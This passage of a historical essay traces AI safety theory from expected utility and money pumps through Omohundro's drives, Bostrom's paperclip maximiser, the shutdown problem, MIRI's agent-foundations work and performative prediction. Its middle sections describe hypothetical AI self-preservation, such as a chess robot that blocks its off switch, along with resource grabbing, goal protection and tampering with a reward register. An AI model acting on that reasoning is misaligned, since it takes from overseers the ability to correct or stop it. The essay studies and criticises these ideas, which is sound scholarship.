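To see how the proof works, suppose an agent would rather spend a week at the seaside than at work, and a week at work than in hospital. It can choose either work or a gamble between the seaside and the hospital. It chooses work if the seaside is very unlikely, and the gamble if the seaside is nearly certain, so it must switch at some probability in between. If it switches when the chance of the seaside is 70%, we give the seaside a utility of 1, the hospital 0 and work 0.7.

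The agent might now face a lottery with a 50% chance of the seaside, a 30% chance of work and a 20% chance of the hospital. By independence, we can replace the week at work with the gamble that the agent finds equally good. The lottery then gives a 71% chance of the seaside (0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) and a 29% chance of the hospital. Since 71% is more than 70%, the agent prefers the lottery to a guaranteed week at work. We can reduce any other lottery over these outcomes to a single chance of the seaside in the same way. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

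The theorem applies even to an agent that has no concept of utility and calculates nothing, because it establishes only that the agent acts *as if* it were maximising utility. This suited people who knew nothing about how future machines would work inside. But the theorem doesn't specify what the agent will want, and it takes the agent's preferences as fixed. The agent may change its beliefs when it learns something, but the theory doesn't describe how its preferences arose or how somebody might change them.

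### Money pumps

The usual argument that a capable machine would satisfy the axioms is that it would otherwise make choices that leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, strongly enough to pay $1 for each improvement. It starts with A. It gives a trader A and a dollar for C, then C and a dollar for B, then B and a dollar for A. It now has A again and $3 less, though it approved of every trade, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump.

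Looking ahead doesn't always stop the agent from losing money. Suppose the trader says, "Pay me $1 now and I'll leave you with A. If you don't, I'll offer you B for A, free. If you refuse that, I'll offer you C for A, also free, and then I'll go." The agent works backwards. It would accept the last offer because it prefers C to A, so it would accept B when offered it, because it prefers B to C. Its choice now is therefore between B and keeping A for $1, and it pays the dollar, even though it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

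Both pumps work only if a trader knows the agent's preferences and those preferences stay the same during the trades. People often escape because nobody is trying to exploit them in this way, or because they get annoyed and change their minds. A money pump therefore shows that circular preferences are a weakness, but not that every agent with them will be harmed by them or get rid of them.

### Omohundro's chess robot

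In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked whether anyone could predict a machine that had rewritten itself many times. Von Foerster had thought it hopeless to predict even far smaller machines from outside. Omohundro argued that self-improvement makes prediction easier, because all such machines converge on the rational agent of von Neumann's economics. He listed four drives they would share: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

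Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in March 2008 and posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He said it did not matter whether a machine used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, as long as it chose the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Unless people designed it very carefully, he said, a robot whose only goal was to play chess would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting being turned off, copying itself onto other machines and stealing resources.

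Omohundro first argued that a machine has a strong reason to improve its own software, because it will then do better at its goal forever after. But a careless change might alter the goal itself, so the machine will first study itself closely and make its goals explicit. When it does, it may find circular preferences. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. Competitors in a market or in nature exploit only the weaknesses they have found. A machine inspecting its own design could look for all of them, and would remove any that were easy to remove. In the limit, it would maximise expected utility.

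The drives then follow from ordinary calculation. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its owners switch it off. If there is a 10% chance that they will, it can expect 900 wins. If blocking the switch would cut that chance to 1% but mean five fewer wins if it keeps running, it can expect 0.99 × 995, or about 985. It therefore blocks the switch, although its goal doesn't mention survival. It also tries to get more computers, because they would let it win more games, and it considers the computers' owners only if its goal includes them. It protects its goal from change as well, because a future self that preferred checkers would play less chess.

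Wiener had worried that an operator would learn too late that he should stop the machine. In Omohundro's account, the operator may know in time, but the machine has a reason to keep him from stopping it. Omohundro didn't think barriers would help for long, since the machine would treat them as problems to solve.

Besides the axioms, the calculation assumes that the robot cares about games far in the future, knows about the switch and can easily block it. A robot that wanted only to find the best move in the current position would lose nothing by being switched off afterwards. Both kinds of robot can satisfy all four axioms, so Omohundro's conclusion that *almost every* powerful system would resist depends on a guess about which goals such systems will have.

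Omohundro also considered a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and increase the number directly. Omohundro's remedy was to state the goal in terms of "what you actually want to happen in the world". Maturana would have objected that a robot, like a nervous system, has access to the world only through its own states. The remedy can still be useful, though. People know their weight only from the scales, yet they understand that adjusting the scales won't make them thinner. A robot with a good enough model of its own register could likewise work out that changing the number doesn't win games. The hard part is getting it to pursue wins rather than a higher number, and Omohundro assumes that someone has already done this.

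### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Yudkowsky had reached decision theory by a different route. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to build a safe advanced AI rather than warn people about it. Burden and colleagues describe his early design for a "Friendly AI", whose main goal would be to become friendlier. It would use Bayesian reasoning to refine its idea of friendliness from experience. A cybernetician would have recognised a machine that corrects its own goal in this way as a feedback system, but Yudkowsky described it in terms of probability. He later dismissed most of his writing from before 2002 as obsolete.

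Yudkowsky's next proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was that a powerful AI should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, as far as their wishes then agreed. He left open how much agreement would be enough. Wiener had doubted that people could state their purposes correctly, but under this proposal they wouldn't have to, because the machine would work out what they meant.

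Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and left open what it would be made of. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so we can't count on a very clever machine to be kind. His instrumental convergence thesis, which extends Omohundro's drives, is that machines with very different goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and protection from interference.

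Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose job is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and stops its overseers from interfering because their interference would mean fewer paperclips.

Giving the machine a modest target, such as making exactly a million paperclips, doesn't remove the danger, because the danger comes from maximising expected utility. The machine would still try to make it as likely as possible that there are exactly a million. Suppose its first count leaves a 1% chance of a mistake, and each recount divides that chance by ten. The chance never reaches zero, so counting again always raises expected utility a little. Bostrom imagined such a machine converting the planet into a machine for counting paperclips. An engineer could avoid this by building a machine that stops when a mistake is unlikely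 enough, as a thermostat turns off the heating when the room is warm enough. But if the machine could rewrite itself, the engineer would also have to find a way to make it keep that stopping rule.

Nate Soares and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute used the same tools to show how hard it is to give such a machine an off switch. Their argument, as Burden and colleagues summarise it, asks how much utility the machine should get when someone presses its shutdown button. If it gets less than it would by carrying on, it will prevent people from pressing the button. If it gets more, it will behave badly enough to make them press it. If its designers make it indifferent, it may take large risks, because a shutdown protects it from the consequences of failure. This is a problem of circular causality, since the machine and its overseers each act on what the other is likely to do, but AI safety researchers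 reached it by asking what an agent would prefer.

Bostrom collected most of these arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, which brought the arguments to a much wider public.

### Does a capable machine have to maximise anything?

AI safety authors often call the argument from money pumps to expected utility a coherence argument. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, credits Omohundro with first sketching it and Yudkowsky with developing it in 2015, though he notes that Yudkowsky's own views are subtler. He breaks the argument into claims, each of which could be false. One is that for every axiom, some series of trades would guarantee a loss for any agent that violates it. Another is that advanced AI will not be exploitable, because its developers will work hard to make it competent. He adds that the conclusion matters in practice only if it helps us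 predict what the AI will do.

Bales thinks the argument fails because nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. The closest case is an agent that will accept no risk of some terrible outcome. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of that outcome, or a 1% risk, or any smaller one. That may be foolish, but each penny removes a risk, so the agent does not face a certain loss. He doubts that advanced AI would have to avoid behaving this way.

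He is right that the argument has a logical gap, but the gap gives little reason to expect AI to be safe. A chess robot that refused any risk of losing its board could violate the continuity axiom and still resist being switched off, perhaps more strongly than a robot that satisfied the axiom.

Completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options, matters more. Suppose an agent cannot rank A against B, and still cannot rank them if A comes with a dollar less. It might swap A for B, and then B for A without the dollar, since it has no preference against either trade. It has then lost a dollar for nothing. But it can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. An agent that follows this rule can have incomplete preferences without losing money through such trades.

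Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that exploitability arguments for completeness all fail for advanced AI. If he is right, a perfectly competent agent could have no preference between being switched off today and being switched off tomorrow, and so no reason to give anything up to keep itself running. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness does succeed for modelling how an AI behaves, which is his purpose, while Thornley asks whether the AI will actually decide by maximising expected utility. But even someone interested only in behaviour would have to keep track of the agent's past. An agent following the rule may accept a swap on Monday and refuse the same swap on Tuesday because of something it gave up in between. In von Foerster's terms it is a non-trivial machine, and a list of its preferences leaves out part of its state.

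Another objection, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pressed in 2018, is that the conclusion may be too weak to be useful. If we can describe outcomes in any way we like, every possible behaviour satisfies the axioms, so we learn nothing from knowing that a machine satisfies them. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if its utility is 1 for every history of the world in which it twitches and 0 for all others.

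Whether an agent counts as rational depends partly on how somebody else describes its choices, which is an ordinary case of observer-dependence. Someone who chooses coffee over tea in the morning and tea over coffee in the afternoon has inconsistent preferences if we list the options as "tea" and "coffee", but consistent ones if we add the time of day. Ashby's pendulum seemed inconsistent for the same reason until the experimenter recorded its speed. The decision theorists who discussed this problem didn't need second-order cybernetics to find it, even though observer-dependence was one of that field's main subjects.

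Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that the machines worth worrying about will have easily described goals about the state of the world, such as making money or winning a war. That's plausible, because people will want machines to do such things, but it is a claim about what people will build, and the axioms don't support it. Bales similarly thinks that working out what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop sometimes matters more than finding the right formal model of how it decides.

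Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously maximise a utility function. They also note that many AI systems learn by maximising expected reward. But a system trained this way may not itself maximise reward, and may instead do something else that happened to earn reward during training.

If an AI's goals come from its training, they depend on the people who rate its answers, test it and decide what to change. Expected utility theory leaves out this process and starts with an agent whose preferences are already complete. The people who made the agent appear in the theory only as things that might be obstacles to it. The founders of AI safety had good reason to start there, because in 2008 nobody was training anything like the machines they had in mind. But this starting point also meant that their main tool left out an observer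 who shapes what is observed.

### Institutes, forums and money

Yudkowsky did more than anyone to teach these tools to newcomers. From 2006 he wrote almost daily essays on probability, decision-making and AI for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 the essays became the core of LessWrong. Readers who came to LessWrong because they were worried about AI or curious about reasoning first learned Bayes's rule and expected utility, then used them in arguments with other readers. Those who wanted to work on AI safety could apply to Yudkowsky's institute, later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or to Bostrom's at Oxford. People moved between these places and used the same vocabulary in all of them.

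Second-order cybernetics had no comparable route into the new field, since von Foerster's laboratory had long been closed. Nobody had to exclude his intellectual descendants from AI safety, because they had no theorem about machines that did not exist yet and the field was recruiting its members elsewhere.

Large donors probably did not cause the field to adopt decision theory and economics, because they came too late. The institutes were small and short of money through the 2000s. Funding grew after the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, when Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder, started to spend heavily on it soon afterwards and gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. By then Omohundro's argument was ten years old and *Superintelligence* was widely read in the field. The money helped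 to spread an approach that a few dozen people had already chosen.

I. J. Good could have connected the two traditions. He became a professor of statistics in Virginia and lived until 2009, long enough to have met most of the people who were quoting him. But he was known for his Bayesian statistics and his idea of an intelligence explosion, and AI safety researchers had already adopted both.

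## 2013–2019: AI safety works out its own theory of self-reference

Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to examine every change to its software, so that no change would alter its goals. He left open how a machine could check a new version of itself that was cleverer than it was. In 2013, Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to questions of this kind. This work, known as agent foundations, became its main focus that year, according to MIRI's own history of its strategy. Its researchers, working in mathematical logic, soon needed a theory of a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, which is roughly what von Foerster had asked for in the 1970s.

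### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began with an agent that acts only on proof. Yudkowsky announced their 2013 draft in a post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The post describes agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve others in turn, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose such an agent wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rules of proof. The agent can't work out everything the successor will do, or it wouldn't need to build one. It knows only that the successor will never act without first proving that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the agent therefore has to prove that any action the successor can prove safe really is safe. Because both use the same rules, the agent has to prove the same thing about itself, that if it can prove an action is safe, then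 the action is safe.

Any sensible reasoner would seem to believe this. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system of proof cannot establish it in general. His theorem applies to any system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, and to any statement P. If the system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

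The proof uses a statement L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then P." Suppose the system can prove L. By checking that proof, it can also prove that L is provable, and from these two results it can prove P. So if L is provable, P is provable too, and the system can follow this reasoning itself. Now suppose the system also proves "if P is provable, then P". It can then conclude that if L is provable, P is true. This is what L states, so the system has proved L and can therefore prove P.

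If a system could prove that any proof it found of "0 = 1" would be correct, it could also prove that 0 = 1. An agent can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement are correct only if it has already proved that statement. If it could do this for every statement in advance, its system would be inconsistent and could prove anything, including that every action is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

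The agent could instead build a successor with weaker rules. Suppose it starts with the rules of arithmetic, adds the assumption that everything they prove is true, then adds the same assumption about the enlarged system, and continues until it has ten such assumptions. It can trust a successor with nine of them, which can trust one with eight, and so on. The agent was supposed to improve itself, but each successor would be a weaker reasoner than the last, and the line would end after ten generations.

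The problem extends beyond arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that Löb's argument needs only a few assumptions about "provable", chiefly that a reasoner can combine its proofs and can tell when it has proved something. Standard logics of knowledge and belief make the same assumptions about "knows" and "believes", and they become inconsistent once they allow self-referential statements.

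*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An agent that is 99% sure of its successor's reasoning doesn't have to assert that all of it is correct. This removes an objection to trusting the successor but doesn't give a reason to trust it. Armstrong offered no positive results, but *Understanding Trust* sketches some for agents that maximise expected utility.

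### Reflective oracles

Two agents that try to predict each other run into a similar difficulty. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) illustrate it in *Reflective Oracles* with a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that can read each other's code. If the first is going to choose heads, the second can predict this and choose tails, but the first can predict that and switch to tails. If each program runs the other to find out what it will do, neither ever finishes.

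Their solution uses an oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query. Each query specifies a program and a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability that the program outputs 1 is greater than p, and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. The program in the query may itself query the same oracle.

A program can ask an oracle whether the program's own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 0.5, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, making q equal to 1. If q were above 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer no, making q equal to 0. Only q = 0.5 is consistent. "This sentence is false" had no consistent value because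 its value had to be 0 or 1, but the oracle's probability of answering yes can be 0.5.

A graph shows why random answers help. Its horizontal axis is q, the current chance of a yes, and its vertical axis is the chance that the rules require. The required chance is 1 when q is below 0.5 and 0 when q is above it, so the graph jumps from top to bottom without meeting the diagonal, where the two chances are equal. But at exactly 0.5 the rules allow any mixture of answers, which fills the jump with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal at 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues use a general version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a consistent set of answers exists for all such programs at once, however they refer to one another.

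More than one set of answers may be consistent. If a program asks the same question about itself but *repeats* the oracle's answer, an oracle that always answers yes and one that always answers no are both right. The same happens in games. Players who use the oracle to maximise their expected utility always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they reach.

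Game theory usually starts with a list of players and treats them differently from everything else. With a reflective oracle, an opponent is part of the environment, no more special than "rocks or clouds". But no ordinary computer could implement such an oracle, and the players need unlimited computing power. As with von Foerster's eigenforms, there is a proof that a fixed point exists but no account of how a real system would reach it.

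### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) brought these problems together under one description, contrasting two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and it may contain copies of her.

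Most theories of rational choice describe someone like Alexei. The best developed is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, which considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI does not appear in any of them. Demski and Garrabrant wanted an equally clear theory of Emmy, and divided the problem into four overlapping parts.

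| Part | What an embedded agent has to do | Why this is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Compare its possible actions | It will take only one of them, and may be able to predict which |
| Embedded world-models | Model a world larger than itself | The model has to fit inside the agent and also include the agent |
| Robust delegation | Build, or become, something cleverer that keeps its goals | It can't follow all of a cleverer successor's reasoning |
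| Subsystem alignment | Keep its own parts working toward its goals | A search for good solutions may produce a part with other goals |

Their example for decision theory is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose Emmy can read her own program, which searches for a proof that $5 is the better choice, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If P is provable, a long enough search will find the proof, and Emmy will take the $5. That makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because she does not take the $10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. Emmy can work this out from her program, so she can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, and she takes the $5.

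The example looks like a trick, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making $10 the default. An agent that looks for the shortest proof about either bill will take the $10 here, though it can still go wrong in a more complicated world. They don't expect real robots to turn down money for this reason. The example shows that we lack a good account of what an agent means by "what would happen if I did something else" when it can predict that it won't.

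Robust delegation includes both the trust problem and its opposite, too much trust. An agent that trusts its future selves without reason may put off a task forever, because every day it is confident that it will do the task tomorrow.

Demski and Garrabrant's discussion of subsystem alignment reaches a conclusion much like Moore's of 1956, though they do not cite him. Suppose we need a program that only ever prints 1, because a single 0 would be a disaster, and we can't understand its code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest such delay among programs of a given length grows faster with length than any function a computer could calculate, and we would have to watch a program for at least that long to be certain it was safe. Moore's one-button machine needed only as many tests as it had states. The new result is far worse because a program's memory has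 no limit.

### How this compares with von Foerster

Alexei watches a game through a screen, much like von Foerster's observer at the peephole, while Emmy is like the observer who takes part in the universe. Von Foerster thought we had to choose which of the two we are. Demski and Garrabrant take it as a fact that a computer is part of the world, and the difficulty for them is working out what follows.

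The mathematics is also related. Löb's statement L is a fixed point of the operation that turns any statement X into "if X is provable, then P". Logicians construct L much as Kauffman constructs GG, by applying something to itself. Kauffman also links eigenforms to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is closely related to Löb's theorem. Both groups took this method from 1930s logic, so the resemblance could have arisen without either group reading the other.

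They disagreed about how much remained to be done. Von Foerster (1979) said in a conference talk, *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, that the "essential conceptual pillars" of a theory of the observer already existed. He meant the mathematics of infinite recursion and a calculus of self-reference that Varela had published in 1975. That was reasonable if the aim was to show that observers can describe themselves without paradox. MIRI's researchers wanted to guarantee that a machine would keep its goals as it became more intelligent, which required more than consistent self-reference.

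Their different aims affected how they read results in logic. In his Paris lecture, von Foerster used Gödel's proof that some questions are undecidable within a logical system to introduce undecidable questions in general, and concluded, "We are free!" Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated Löb's theorem as an engineering obstacle. Gödel's theorem gives us less freedom than von Foerster suggested. If a system of arithmetic is consistent, a mathematician can add the assumption that it is *inconsistent* without creating a contradiction, but the assumption would still be false.

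MIRI also had a stricter standard of success. Von Foerster never made his account of objects rigorous, while Fallenstein and her co-authors specified which queries their programs could make and proved that consistent answers existed. We can therefore check their work and see where it applies. Much of it doesn't apply to real machines, because it describes agents that have unlimited computing power or act only on what they can prove.

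The largest difference is that second-order cybernetics asked about the scientist who describes a system, while MIRI asked about the agent that the scientist describes. *Embedded Agency* comes close to asking about the scientist in one passage. The right choice between $5 and $10 seems obvious to us, and Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because we are outside the problem. When we try different agents in it, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which Emmy cannot do from inside it. They wonder whether they are fooling themselves by setting up problems this way.

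Von Foerster would probably have pursued that thought, but Demski and Garrabrant drop it. They reply that calling these alternatives subjective "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because intelligent agents do somehow make decisions, and we still have to explain how. That is a fair criticism of much second-order cybernetics, which often stopped after pointing out that a description depends on an observer. But their reply leaves out that the people who design an AI system are also part of its world, which matters for safety. These designers do appear under robust delegation, as agents trying to build a trustworthy successor, but the theory includes little about how their own ways of studying the successor might mislead them.

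Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, did examine the researchers' own position. He began with the philosophical problem that nobody can know anything reliably without already knowing something reliably. Alignment researchers therefore have to make assumptions they can't establish, for example about whether moral facts exist. Worley advised them to choose the assumptions least likely to make them accept an unsafe design, because wrongly rejecting a safe one would do much less harm. Von Foerster also thought that we have to choose our answers to undecidable questions, but Worley gave a reason for preferring one answer to another. He took the problem from epistemologists such as William Alston and Roderick Chisholm, so even this concern with the researcher came from outside cybernetics.

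Neither *Reflective Oracles* nor *Embedded Agency* cites any work in cybernetics. The 19 references in *Reflective Oracles* are mostly to game theory, statistics, logic and AI. The only member of the Macy group among them is Leonard Savage, who is cited for his decision theory. *Embedded Agency* lists about sixty works, many of them by MIRI's own researchers. When it questions whether an agent should picture the world as if from outside, it cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986). AI safety came closest to von Foerster's subject in these two papers, and their references lead back to logic and economics, so they are unlikely to have borrowed from him without acknowledgment.

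### What became of the work by 2026

MIRI had already moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research by the time *Embedded Agency* appeared. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priority, having become, in its words, "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve alignment in time. That June, MIRI announced in its newsletter that it was parting with the agent foundations team, whose research it did not expect to produce significant results soon enough. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (posting as abramdemski, 2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

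Research on this mathematics has continued without the team. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends reflective oracles to players who know neither the rules of their game nor their opponents' strategies. It proves that some strategies still approach a Nash equilibrium, and that a computer could approximate these strategies ever more closely but could not calculate how close it was. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related oracle to describe learners that consider possible worlds containing other learners of the same kind.

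Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers a program that cooperates if it can find a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program will cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will. If there is a short enough proof that both will cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this conditional from their code, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such a proof exists. This method requires each program to prove things about the other's code, and proving things about a neural network is much harder, even with a complete copy of it.

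Researchers working on self-improving AI still cite the Löbian obstacle but aim for less than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) concludes that better measures of success cannot remove the difficulty self-reference creates, and that a system can avoid it only by limiting how many changes it considers and how long it evaluates them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification and requires only that a system trust its successor approximately, for a limited time.

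## 1954–2023: predictions that change what they predict

MIRI's researchers worked on reasoners that have to include themselves in their own theories. Economists had long worried about the other kind of reflexivity, in which a description changes what it describes. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with von Neumann, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He thought that any forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the outcome, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023).

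### Forecasts that come true after publication

Two papers from 1954 answered him. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with prices. The other, by Herbert Simon, who came to Dartmouth as an AI researcher two years later, dealt with elections. A published forecast can change the vote because some voters join the candidate who seems to be winning and others rally to the one who seems to be losing.

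Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 60% would be wrong because she would then get 55%, and a forecast of 55% would be wrong because she would get 57.5%. A forecast of 56⅔% would be correct, because it lowers her share by 3⅓ points to 56⅔%.

The 1954 papers proved that such a forecast exists whenever the response has no jumps. Let f(p) be the candidate's share of the vote after forecast p, with both between 0 and 1. Since f(0) can't be less than 0 and f(1) can't be more than 1, the difference f(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p in that range, which means f(p) = p. With more than one quantity to forecast, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but the idea is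 the same.

Von Foerster used fixed points to explain objects 22 years after Simon applied them to election forecasts. Simon's operation consisted of publishing a forecast and counting votes, so it was much better specified than von Foerster's example of handling a cup.

The forecaster can't use the proof to work out which number to publish. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that she would need to know f, including how far people will believe her, so she may never find the correct forecast even though it exists. Votes also come in whole numbers, so f can't be strictly continuous. This hardly matters if voters change their minds one at a time, but matters a great deal if thousands of them react when a forecast crosses 50%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved economies a statistically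 correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Economists nevertheless built on the result. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations back to the 1954 proofs. The theory assumes that people's forecasts agree on average with those of the relevant economic model. Simon and Modigliani both disliked it. Machine learning took almost nothing from this work, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, and until recently its theory assumed that a model's predictions do not affect the data.

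### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped that assumption. A performative prediction is one whose use changes the data it is meant to predict. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make the borrower more likely to default.

In their notation, θ stands for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people use that model. A loss function measures the model's errors, and its average over a distribution is the risk. They then define two ways for a model to be good:

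- A *performatively stable* model has the lowest risk on the data that its own use produces. Someone who retrained it on those data would get the same model back, so it is a fixed point of retraining.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest risk when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

Suppose a model predicts a single number, θ, is trained to minimize squared error, and the outcome averages 10 + 0.5θ after each prediction. The average minimizes squared error, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + 0.5θ. A first prediction of 10 leads to 15, then 17.5, and approaches 20. This is von Foerster's "divide by two and add one" with ten in place of one. Slopes other than 0.5 give different results.

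| Average outcome after prediction θ | Predictions under retraining | Stable point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5θ | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, 19.4 | 20, approached from every start |
| 10 + 1.2θ | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 | −50, but retraining moves away from it |
| 10 − 1.2θ | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9, 15.9 | About 4.5, with swings that keep growing |

The last row shows the growing swings that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described in 1943 for a machine that corrects too strongly.

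The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues is that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data can move when θ changes by one unit, γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as θ changes, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by εβ/γ or less. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only when ε is below 1. In the first row of the table, ε is 0.5, and the distance from the stable point of 20 halves each round, from 10 to 5 to 2.5. In the other two rows, ε is 1.2, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

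*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, confirms that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one of the three assumptions fails. Neural networks generally violate the assumption about γ, because their loss does not curve upward everywhere. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one can converge in more cases. In the last row of the table, for example, if we pool the two most recent sets of data, the predictions run 10, −2, 5.2, 8.1, 2.0, 3.9 and settle near 4.5. Pooling doesn't produce convergence in the middle row, where each prediction pushes the outcome further in the same direction.

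### Stable predictions can be bad ones

In the first row of the table, the stable prediction of 20 is also optimal as long as the outcomes are equally spread out whatever the model predicts. Now suppose that higher predictions also make the outcome more erratic, with a variance of 2θ. The average squared error is then

(10 − 0.5θ)² + 2θ,

which is 40 at the stable point of 20 but only 36 at θ = 16. Someone who wants the smallest error should therefore predict 16, knowing that the outcome will average 18. The prediction is wrong on purpose, because a lower prediction makes the world easier to predict.

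A model can reduce its prediction error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. A video service can learn what its viewers like, or it can steer them toward liking what it already predicts well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data that a stable model produces give no reason to change it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available, the one with the highest risk on the data it produces.

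The existence of stable predictions is now less of a problem than their quality. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, considers cases where predictions affect outcomes but not the facts they are based on. He proves that an efficient algorithm can always find predictions that match the outcomes on average, even if the response has jumps, provided the predictor may choose at random between nearby values. (Reflective oracles used randomness in a similar way.)

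Perdomo mentions schools whose counsellors give extra attention to pupils on one side of a threshold, which creates a jump of this kind. Suppose a school helps every pupil whose predicted chance of dropping out is at least 50%, and that help cuts the true chance from 80% to 30%. No single prediction can be right, because any prediction of at least 50% makes the true chance 30%, and any lower prediction leaves it at 80%. But the school could randomly give 60% of the pupils a prediction of 50% and the rest 49.9%. Of every 100 pupils, 18 of the 60 who got help would drop out, along with 32 of the 40 who didn't, for a total of 50, as predicted. If the school had instead predicted 80% for everybody, the prediction would have been badly wrong, but only 30 would have dropped out.

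In his own, more abstract example, an event's chance is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Predictions near 50% pass every test in his definition, but their average squared error is about 0.25, the largest possible here. Always predicting 0%, or always 100%, would reduce the error to 0.01.

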